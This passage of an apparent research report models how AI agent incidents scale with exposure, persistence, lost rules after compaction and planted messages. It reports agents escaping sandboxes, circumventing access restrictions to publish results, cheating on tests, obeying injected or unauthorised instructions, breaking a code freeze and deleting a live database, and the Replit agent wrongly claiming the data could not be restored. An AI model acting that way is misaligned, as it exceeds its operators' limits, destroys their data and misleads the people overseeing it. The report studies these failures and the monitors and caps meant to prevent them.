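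The irreversible share is the study's closest measure to an opportunity rate. OpenAI's figures for Codex allow a rough comparison. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit certain files and run commands without network access, and it needs approval to act outside it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions by staff at OpenAI, which Trębacz and colleagues describe as illustrative, 720 needed approval. A second agent reviewed them in place of a person and refused seven. The last column of the table applies each rate to a session of 40 actions, roughly the average for Claude Code.

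| What the developer counted | Per 10,000 actions | Per 100 sessions of 40 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the sandbox (OpenAI staff) | 720 | 288 |
| Apparently irreversible actions (Anthropic API) | 80 | 32 |
| Actions the reviewing agent refused (OpenAI staff) | 7 | about 3 |

The first two rows differ ninefold, and both probably overstate the opportunities for serious harm, since most actions outside the sandbox are harmless network requests and most irreversible emails hurt nobody. Both rows also miss some opportunities. Overwriting a database, for example, is reversible only if the company has a backup. The third row counts refused actions, which the agent tried to take, so it already includes propensity. A forecaster who multiplied it by propensity again would predict far too few incidents.

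Anthropic did not publish some of the most useful combinations, including the overlap between irreversible and unattended calls. If irreversible calls were as likely as others to have a person involved, about two calls in a thousand would be both irreversible and unattended. Companies may well involve a person more often in irreversible actions, which would make the true figure lower.

Because calls can't be joined into sessions, the data also don't show how the sample's roughly 8,000 irreversible calls are spread across agents. They might come from 8,000 agents that each made one or from 80 agents that each made a hundred, and in the second case incidents would come in clusters. Joining calls would also show sequences that are riskier than their individual steps. Reading a settings file is low-risk, and connecting to a database may be too, but an agent that does one after the other may have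 just found a live password.

### A change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check now reviews actions in place of the user, and in the experiment with paid testers it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In late October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. At OpenAI, most use of the Codex desktop app already runs with an automated reviewer, and sessions stop for a person's approval about 1/200 as often as they do under manual approval.

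The February curves describe users who had to switch off manual approval themselves. Most new sessions on these plans now start without it, a change that no forecast extending those curves would have included. The change lets agents run unattended for longer, but it may still reduce incidents if the check works as well on real commands as on the planted ones.

Anthropic reports that among user sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

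Outsiders can't easily check such figures, because a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results.

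## Longer tasks: how risk builds up over an agent's successive attempts

Each new generation of models can finish longer tasks, and on a longer task an agent is more likely to meet an obstacle that it cannot get past within its operator's limits. How much the risk grows depends largely on whether the agent then gives up, keeps trying or goes outside those limits.

### The length of task that models can finish

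The usual measure of task length is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, has an agent attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. This length is measured in human working time, and the agent may take much less or much more time.

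The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

horizon at success rate p = T × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>,

where T is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values imply a β of about 0.58, which puts the 90% horizon at just under seven minutes.

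On its current task set, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached at least 16. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

The reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. When an agent solves nearly every task, the data don't include lengths at which it fails half the time, so the estimate of its horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set nearly saturated. In March,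 METR corrected a fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

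For a forecast, the growth rate matters more than the latest value, and estimates of it differ widely.

| Estimate of METR's trend | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Figure in the November coverage | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

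Much of the difference comes from the choice of starting year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis of the January data, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) uses a large share of computing budgets and has less room to expand.

The estimated doubling time for a given period is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and this possible bias remains untested.

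A second problem is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons as models passed through that range may be a poor guide to how fast they will improve on longer tasks.

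Horizons are shorter in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four percentages gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. The fit is crude because it uses only two points for each month, and researchers may have given agents different work as the agents improved.

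Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do on the job. He also says that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He seems right that benchmarks overstate the horizon, since two hours is far below 16. But the growth of the 50% horizon is within the range of METR's estimates.

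None of these rates measures growth in exposure. The horizon measures how long a task agents can finish, and most tasks that users assign are much shorter. Claude Code's median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months while METR's horizons kept doubling. The horizon also doesn't show how failed runs end. An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and in those runs it may have given up, run out of time or done something its operator had forbidden.

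### How a run can end

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models these endings separately. A run consists of up to K successive attempts, where K is the attempt budget.

Take the online shop's agent again, and suppose that one week the copy of the order database won't load. At each attempt, one of four things can happen:

- The agent finds a permitted way to load the copy and finishes the report, which is approved completion.
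- It tells the developer that the copy is unavailable and stops, which is safe stopping.
- It logs in to the live database with the password from the settings file. This is an out-of-scope effect, or escape.
- None of these happens and the run continues. The agent may have retried the copy, or it may have tried the live database and been refused.

An action is out of scope if it exceeds the operator's limits, whatever the agent intended. An escape may not be serious, so a forecast of serious incidents has to either use a narrower definition or multiply the expected number of escapes by the share that are serious.

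A hazard is the chance that a run still in progress ends in a particular way at the next attempt. Bouke writes s for the hazard of completion, g for safe stopping and e for escape. A monitor that can shut the run down adds a fourth hazard, d. The sum of the hazards, h, is the chance that the run ends at the next attempt for any reason.

The escape hazard is e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it take effect. If the shop's agent tries the live password in 2% of attempts and the login works in half of those, e is 1%.

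Multiplying the chance of an opportunity by propensity gives the same *e*, but it divides the risk differently. Propensity is the chance that the agent acts when it has an opportunity, while *a* is the chance that it tries at all, including when it would be blocked. Bouke points out that *a* also depends on more than the agent itself. An agent that has just been refused may try something else, and what it tries affects whether it succeeds.

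Two studies in Bouke's review recorded both attempts and effects. In the first, agents attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and carried it out in 41%. In the second, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and carried it out in 3. The agents tried about equally often, but they succeeded in half of the runs with an attempt in the first environment and about an eighth in the second. These rates are per run, so they don't give the per-attempt a and b that the model uses.

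### Adding up the attempts

For a run to end in escape at, say, its fourth attempt, it must first get through three attempts without ending. If the hazards stay constant, the chance of that is (1 − h)³, and the chance of then escaping is e. Adding up the corresponding chances for every attempt up to K gives

chance of escape within K attempts = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)<sup>K</sup>].

Bouke's example has ten attempts and no safe stopping. If completion and escape each have a 1% chance per attempt, h is 2% and the formula gives a 9.1% chance of escape (Bouke prints 9.2%). If each has a 10% chance, the chance of escape is 44.6%. Escape is as likely as completion in both cases, so their relative likelihood is not enough to predict the risk, which also depends on the attempt budget and how quickly runs end.

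If only an escape could end a run early, a 10% chance of escape on each of ten attempts would give a 65% chance of escape overall. The chance is only 44.6% because many runs finish their task first.

Rearranging the formula connects it to the basic identity. The average number of attempts in a run is [1 − (1 − h)<sup>K</sup>]/h, so the chance of escape is e times that average. The average can never exceed 1/h, however large the budget, so longer tasks do not raise risk without limit.

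For example, suppose that at each attempt an agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping, a 1.9% chance of stopping safely and an 8% chance of completing its task. Then h is 10%, a run averages at most 10 attempts, and the risk of escape levels off at 1%. On a task eight times as long, the chance of completion per attempt might be 1%. A run would then average up to 33 attempts, and the risk would level off at 3.3%. If task length grew eightfold in a year, which is a doubling every four months, escapes per run would grow about 3.3-fold. Making the task even longer could not push the risk above 5%, because the agent would eventually stop by itself.

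A constant completion hazard poorly describes a task with 200 necessary steps, since no agent can finish it on the first step. But as long as stopping and escape have constant hazards, the risk still cannot exceed e/(e + g), regardless of when completion becomes possible.

### Tasks that the agent cannot finish within its limits

If the agent has no permitted way to finish, s is zero and the ceiling becomes e/(e + g + d). If the agent also never stops and nobody shuts it down, it will eventually escape, provided e is above zero.

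The table assumes the same 0.1% escape hazard throughout and no monitor.

| | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task (8% completion, 1.9% stopping) | 0.65% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Impossible task, 1.9% stopping | 0.91% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Impossible task, 0.1% stopping | 0.99% | 9.1% | 43% |

A safety test limited to ten attempts would show little difference between the three rows. At 1,000 attempts, the persistent agent on an impossible task escapes about 43 times as often as the agent on a solvable one, though both have the same chance of escape on each attempt.

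Suppose that 90% of a company's tasks are solvable and 10% are impossible, and that the agent rarely gives up on the impossible ones, as in the last row. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, 5.2% of all runs end in escape, and the impossible tasks account for more than four fifths of those escapes. By the fiftieth attempt, nearly all runs on solvable tasks have ended, and 95% of the remaining runs are on impossible tasks. Capping runs at 50 attempts reduces escapes to 1.4% of runs and lowers the completion rate on solvable tasks by less than half a percentage point.

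The best published evidence that impossible tasks matter this much comes from the OpenAI evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unsanctioned message board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents probably worked longer on the unsolved tasks and so had more time to post, which means this figure is not a ratio of hazards. A task that no model has solved may also be very hard rather than impossible.

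Agents often fail to recognise impossible tasks. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), Cheng, Cai and colleagues removed a tool that each task needed. Bouke reports that across nine models, agents wrongly carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of 1,036 such tasks.

Giving agents a way to stop may help considerably. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on 9% when it could flag a task for a person instead. The benchmark did not record flags as a separate outcome, so the drop might reflect more stopping, a lower tendency to cheat, or both, any of which would benefit an operator.

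An agent also needs a working way to stop. Bouke describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. The model then tried to give up seven more times. Someone reading an ordinary log of that run would see an agent that never stopped.

### The largest budget within a tolerance

An operator can also use the formula to choose the budget. Let ε (epsilon) be the largest acceptable chance of escape per run. The requirement is

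(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)<sup>K</sup>] ≤ ε.

Dividing by e/h and rearranging gives (1 − h)<sup>K</sup> ≥ 1 − εh/e. Taking logarithms then gives

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h).

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − h) is negative. The largest budget is the right-hand side, rounded down. If ε is at least e/h, the risk levels off before it reaches the tolerance, so any budget is acceptable.

If the tolerated chance of escape is 2%, the hazards in the table imply no cap on attempts for the solvable task. For the impossible task, the cap is 25 attempts if the agent stops in 1.9% of attempts and 20 if it stops in 0.1%. The two caps are close because stopping reduces the risk only gradually. After 20 attempts, a third of the runs with the higher stopping rate have ended, but the chance of escape is still 1.7%, compared with just under 2.0% at the lower rate.

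A 2% tolerance would be far too high for most companies, because at 10,000 runs a month it permits 200 escapes. To expect no more than one escape a month, a company needs a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. With an escape hazard (e) of 0.1%, a single attempt carries ten times that risk, so the company would have to reduce e before any budget could meet the tolerance. If e were one in a million and the agent stopped in only 0.1% of attempts, the budget could be up to 105 attempts.

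Halving a has the same effect on e as halving b. Bouke assigns a mostly to developers, who can change it through training and instructions, and b mostly to operators, who control isolation, permissions and credentials. The online shop can't retrain the model, but it can lower b by deleting the password from the settings file.

### When the chance per attempt changes

The budget formula relies on the hazards being constant. They may not be if, for example, the agent knows its budget and behaves differently as the budget runs out. Bouke warns that an escape rate measured at 20 attempts can't be extrapolated to 200 without a model of how the agent responds to its limit.

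Hazards can also appear to change when they don't. In the mixed workload above, 7.2% of runs complete at the first attempt, but only 0.4% of the runs that reach the fifty-first attempt complete there. The rate falls because the solvable tasks have dropped out, not because any task has become harder to complete. An analyst who extrapolated from the first attempt would expect under 1% of runs to last beyond 50 attempts, but 9.5% do, and those long runs carry much of the risk.

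People who approve actions get worse at it over time. If approval by the testers in Anthropic's experiment were the only barrier, b would rise from 0.83 to 0.95 over a session, raising the escape hazard by about 14%. Fatigue matters little here because the testers caught so few commands even at the start.

A decision to stop may not last either. Bouke cites HopRefusalBench, a test of agents that answer questions by searching. When agents kept searching, they overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of their initially correct refusals. The formula treats stopping as final, so it understates the risk when an agent or a user resumes the run.

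OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest real example of a changing hazard. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work on hard problems for very long periods and was using it internally under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them. The new one often kept trying, and some of its attempts went outside the sandbox.

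In one evaluation, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model, and it found a real improvement. It was told to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

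Under the competing-hazards model, the difference has two possible causes. The new model may have been more likely to find a way out at each attempt, or it may have made many more attempts. Persistence alone can have a large effect. On an impossible task with an escape hazard of 0.1%, reducing the stopping hazard from 20% to 1% raises the ceiling on the probability of escape from 0.5% to 9.1%, with no change in a or b. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of attempts, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

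OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions in long runs, which would make the risk rise as a run went on. It reports that after it trained the model to remember its instructions better, the model followed them for longer.

The company paused access while it worked on this and other safeguards. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. Checking actions one at a time had not been enough, because a series of acceptable steps could add up to something nobody would have approved. When the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the session and alert the user.

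In Bouke's terms, a monitor that can end runs adds to d and lowers the upper limit on escape, while one that only records does not change the risk. OpenAI's monitor falls between these because the user can let a paused session continue, so its effect on d depends on how carefully users check paused sessions.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The post does not include a catch rate or the number of runs. If a serious circumvention happened once in 10,000 runs, a few thousand runs would probably include none.

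### An audit of 22 incidents and 102 evaluations

Bouke also checked whether published evidence could supply the model's hazards, auditing 22 incidents and 102 safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026.

Six of the incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits. For nine others, the reports do not make clear whether a permitted solution existed. In 13 incidents the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help, and five other reports are unclear on this point. In three intrusions during security tests, Google's Gemini did stop once it recognised that its target was real.

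These counts come from a group of known failures, so they don't give the rate at which agents persist in general. All but one of the incidents took place in evaluations, internal tests or training. The exception, the deletion of a production database, most resembles the risks an ordinary company faces.

In 20 of the 22 cases, the environment let an out-of-scope action take effect. This is weak evidence that b is high, because an attempt that a firewall blocks seldom leads to a published report. Bouke therefore does not estimate b from the incidents. Two extractors working independently also agreed in only 55% of the incidents on whether the task was feasible, so the coding was hard to reproduce on this important point.

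Of the 102 evaluations, 87 recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification, but only 26 recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. The published results of 79 did not separate runs that used up their budget from runs that failed for other reasons, so an agent that gave up at the third attempt can look the same as one that was still probing at the hundredth.

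The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time. If an agent makes 30 calls a minute, an escape hazard of 0.1% per tool call is a much greater risk than 0.1% per minute. In ninety of the evaluations, it was unclear whether the agent knew its budget.

No evaluation in the audit recorded all the data the model requires. The closest was a study of reasoning effort with 840 runs. It logged blocked and successful attempts separately and identified runs that used up their budget, but did not record safe stops. An operator can collect the missing data from its own agents by logging, for every attempt, whether the agent went outside its scope, whether that action took effect, and whether the agent tried to stop and the software allowed it to stop.

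## Whether propensity stays fixed: experiments that add and remove unsafe opportunities

Logs show how an agent behaved under past conditions, but a forecast also depends on how it will behave under new ones. The invented company in the first example forecast six times as many incidents from six times the exposure by assuming that propensity would stay at 1 in 1,000. That forecast is too low if longer runs or wider access make an agent more likely to do harm when it has the chance, and too high if newer models are less likely to do so.

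Ordinary usage data can't settle whether propensity stays fixed, because companies change the model, the tools and the tasks at the same time. An experiment can change one and keep the others constant.

### Pressure, lost rules and an unsafe tool

In *The Missing Boundary*, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent gave agents legitimate office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment. The agents always had a permitted course of action. The researchers switched three factors on and off independently:

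- Goal pressure added urgency to the prompt, such as a release window about to close, without changing what the agent was allowed to do.
- Lost constraints meant that the agent could no longer see what its operator had forbidden.
- An unsafe opportunity was a tool that let the agent overstep its limits. It appeared only after the agent had completed the permitted steps, and the agent never needed it.

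The second factor imitates compaction, which happens in long runs. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context. When a run fills the context, the agent's software usually replaces the history with a summary and continues. The researchers used summaries that kept the goal and the progress so far but omitted the prohibitions.

The experiment varied three factors with two settings each, giving eight conditions. Five mid-tier models each attempted six kinds of task five times in every condition, for 1,200 runs. The researchers counted a violation only if an unauthorised action took effect, so blocked attempts did not count. The table combines the runs with and without goal pressure.

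| | No unsafe tool | Unsafe tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules intact | 0 of 300 runs | 28 of 300 (9.3%) |
| Rules lost | 0 of 300 runs | 165 of 300 (55%) |

Goal pressure mattered much less. In runs with both lost rules and an unsafe tool, it raised the violation rate from 49% to 61%, and one of the five models had a slightly lower rate under pressure.

The researchers then combined all three factors in ten new kinds of task, and agents violated their limits in 62% of 250 runs. Rates ranged from 30% to 92% across models and from 20% to 100% across tasks. When they repeated the 250 runs with the rules still visible, agents committed no violations, although the unsafe tool remained available.

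One of these tasks was to prepare a plan for undoing a failed software release. The instructions forbade the agent to carry out the plan and told it to wait for the release owner if a check failed. A check then failed, and a tool for changing the live system appeared. The model Hy4 asked the owner what to do when the summary included the prohibition, but changed the live system itself when the summary omitted it.

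In 100 runs on four of the ten tasks, agents committed no violations after compaction when the summary kept the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, the violation rate was 87%. That figure reuses runs from the ten-task experiment, and those four tasks had the highest rates of the ten. The other six averaged 45%.

### What the experiment says about the basic identity

The design guaranteed the two zeros in the table, because without an unauthorised action to execute, nothing an agent did could count as a violation. The zeros fit the product form, since a product is zero when any factor is zero, but they show only that the simulation worked. The claim that harm requires an opportunity still rests mainly on logic.

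Agents skipped a required check, confirmation or wait in 31% of the 1,200 runs, but only 16% of runs ended in a violation. Many of these lapses had no consequences because the agent had no unsafe tool. An operator who saw no incidents in such runs might wrongly conclude that the agent was careful and give it more access, and similar lapses could then cause harm.

The other column is evidence against a fixed propensity. Both rows used the same models, tasks and unsafe tool, but a violation was about six times as likely when the agent had lost the rules. Propensity therefore depends on what is in the agent's context when the opportunity arises, as well as on the model.

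A forecaster also cannot estimate propensity from what a model says without tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models the same requests with and without a tool for moving money in a simulated bank. The rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to avoid the limit. Llama 3.1 never recommended a violation when it could only reply in text. With the tool, it attempted or made a forbidden transfer in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B broke no rules on the plain requests, so the effect of adding the tool depends heavily on the model.

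### How often long runs lose their rules

Tencent's researchers removed the rules on purpose, so their 55% doesn't show how often agents lose rules in practice. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using agents that had to rebuild a program from scratch. Their three rules were not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and not to derive the new program from the old one.

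On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65. The agents wrote their own summaries, and the prompt asked them to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule seldom comes back. Some of the increase may instead reflect which runs lasted long enough to need thirty summaries, because the OpenAI models dropped more rules than Claude Opus 4.6 and may have written most of the late summaries.

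Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions that included a compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, such as a search box, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone, such as a live database.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) connects lost rules to harmful actions without removing the rules by hand. Each agent received a rule, did a long stretch of routine work and then got a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke it while the full history was visible. After the history was compacted into a summary once, they broke it in 30% of runs. In a wider comparison that included deliberate attacks on the summary, agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where it survived compaction, but broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it did not.

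Violation rates depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for writing summaries may therefore raise propensity without changing the agent.

Chen's results are less alarming for the most serious actions. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but the increase was 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway. After compaction, agents deleted data from a production database in about three of 21 runs and did not disclose a customer's social security number in any. A forecaster should not apply the sixfold increase from the Tencent experiment to every kind of harm.

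Agents can also overlook a rule that is still in their context. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe completions was 11.4 percentage points higher when it had to recover a constraint from a long history than when the constraint was stated explicitly. All seven models tested had more trouble recovering constraints from long histories than from short ones.

Operators may raise propensity when they set agents up for long tasks. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks that they could finish only by breaking a documented rule, such as shrinking a database by deleting records under a legal hold. One version of the prompt told the agent to complete the task, and the software sent up to six reminders when the agent tried to stop. This raised the violation rate from 29% to 58%. The rate for the one commercial model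 rose from zero to 27%.

Some of that increase may come from extra attempts rather than a higher chance of violation at each attempt, because the reminders lower the stopping hazard described earlier. Goal pressure had a much smaller effect in the Tencent experiment, where the agent always had a permitted option and got no reminders to keep going.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in records of long runs. Its audit found 65 unsafe actions, none necessary for the task and 75% irreversible. Many came late, when agents deleted files or freed resources to keep going as the context filled. Long runs contain more late steps, so a count of late unsafe actions doesn't by itself show that each step became riskier.

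### Hazards that agents read and obey

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* tests a different trigger, hazards planted in the agent's environment. Its researchers tested 16 models in over 200,000 runs, using 618 tasks set in a simulated set of everyday apps. Each task had a matched control, an otherwise identical environment without the hazards.

One hazard, which the researchers call an authority cue, was a message from somebody who knows the user but has no right to change the task. For example, the user asks the agent to set a particular password, and a friend's email suggests another one. Agents obeyed the message or made the same mistake in 47.6% of the runs where they read it, and they still made that mistake in 7.1% of the runs where they didn't. They followed requests involving money or credentials about as often as requests for changes the user could easily undo.

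The agent could have set the wrong password whether or not it read the email, so the opportunity existed either way, and reading the email made the agent nearly seven times as likely to take it. A forecaster could instead count each misleading message that an agent reads as one opportunity, but would then have to add the 7.1% separately. Under either rule, an agent that reads more messages on a longer task will go wrong more often.

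The agents determined which messages they read, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. Weaker models read fewer messages, so they account for a disproportionate share of the runs behind the 7.1%.

More capable models came across many more of the hazards. The correlation between a model's success on the control tasks and the share of authority cues it read was 0.97. How often models obeyed the cues they read varied much more. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of runs in which the model read the message, and the second is the share of those runs in which it did the wrong thing.

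| Model | Request from a contact | Injected instruction | Request to change an app outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 54%, 41% | 44%, 22% | 35%, 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95%, 57% | 64%, 17% | 90%, 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96%, 20% | 69%, 1% | 94%, 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96%, 37% | 71%, 0% | 94%, 35% |

The two newest models, Astra and Fable 5.1, almost never followed injected instructions. Astra also obeyed contacts less often than any other model tested, which more than offset the fact that it read more of their messages. It acted unsafely in 19% of all runs with such a message, compared with 26% for Qwen3.5, the weakest model, and 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For requests to change other apps, Fable 5.1 had higher exposure and higher propensity than Qwen3.5.

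The first figure in each cell probably overstates how often agents would find such messages in real use. In 195 of the 206 scenarios, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages before starting. They also told agents never to ask anyone for confirmation, which ruled out the most natural response to a conflicting request.

### Evidence that longer tasks add less risk

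In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a simulated attacker tried to make an agent misbehave in 180 scenarios. Extending the conversation from four turns to ten raised the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4%. If the chance of failure had been the same on every turn, about 76% of runs would have been unsafe after ten turns. So the chance of failure per turn fell among the runs still going, perhaps only because the easily misled agents had already dropped out, as the solvable tasks did in the mixed workload earlier. The unsafe share rose more, from 62.9% to 80.0%, in the category for failures that build up over many steps.

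*BLINDSPOT* (2026) found failures that came later. None of the 16 unsafe runs it tracked went wrong in the first four turns, and half had gone wrong by turn 11. However, agents based on the strongest models seldom refused at first and then committed a violation, while agents based on weaker models did so much more often.

Salle and colleagues' data also suggest that better models may lose fewer rules. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never dropped all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, and the newer GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76. Larger contexts also help because agents need fewer summaries. The two GPT models summarized their context 15 to 28 times per run with a limit of 160,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but at most about twice with a limit of 380,000.

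In the same runs, agents that cheated did so before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have started the cheating. Cheating may even cause the loss, if an agent that is already breaking a rule is less likely to restate it.

Newer models also do better on some older tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on 2025 scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. They also warn against comparing models by failure rates in their new scenarios. They adjusted the scenarios until particular models failed, so another model's low rate may only mean they hadn't found its weakness. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

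### A forecast with two propensities

The Tencent study's violation rates are far too high to use directly, because its unsafe tool appeared at a tempting moment, sometimes just after the permitted route had failed. In ordinary use, an agent whose folder contains a live password will usually have no reason to use it. The researchers state that their pooled rates are not deployment rates. The study also used simulated tools and mid-tier models, which makes its rates harder to apply to a company running a newer model.

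The ratio between the two rows is more useful, and a forecaster can try it as one scenario. Let q be the share of opportunities that arise after the agent has lost the relevant rule. Then

average propensity = (1 − q) × propensity with the rule + q × propensity without it.

If losing the rule makes harm 5.9 times as likely, as in the Tencent table, and longer runs raise q from 5% to 20%, average propensity rises to about 1.6 times its earlier level. The invented company would then expect 1.9 incidents a month instead of the 1.2 it forecast from exposure alone. If the agent almost never did harm while it could see the rule, as in the ten further tasks, average propensity would quadruple and the company would expect 4.8 incidents a month.

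Operators can limit this growth by keeping q small. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many agent programs preserve during compaction. Repeating the rule after every compaction took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Operators who do this have better reason to assume that propensity stays fixed, at least until they change the model. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed the misleading messages from contacts almost three times as often as GPT-6 Astra, a larger difference than the 1.6-fold rise above.

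## Production credentials: the Replit database deletion and its replication

Researchers in the Tencent experiment deliberately gave agents an unsafe tool, but Replit's agent had one by default in July 2025 because Replit kept a customer's test and live data in the same database.

Replit is a company whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for his company, SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

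Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from its database queries and responded with destructive commands. The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried anyway and succeeded. On 20 July the agent broke the freeze again, seconds after Lemkin had posted that there was no way to enforce one.

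The deletion has two possible causes. The agent ignored a clear instruction, which is a matter of propensity, and it could reach customer data from a development task, which is a matter of permission. SaaStr admits it never imagined that development and production shared a database. If the databases had been separate, the same commands would have deleted only Lemkin's test data.

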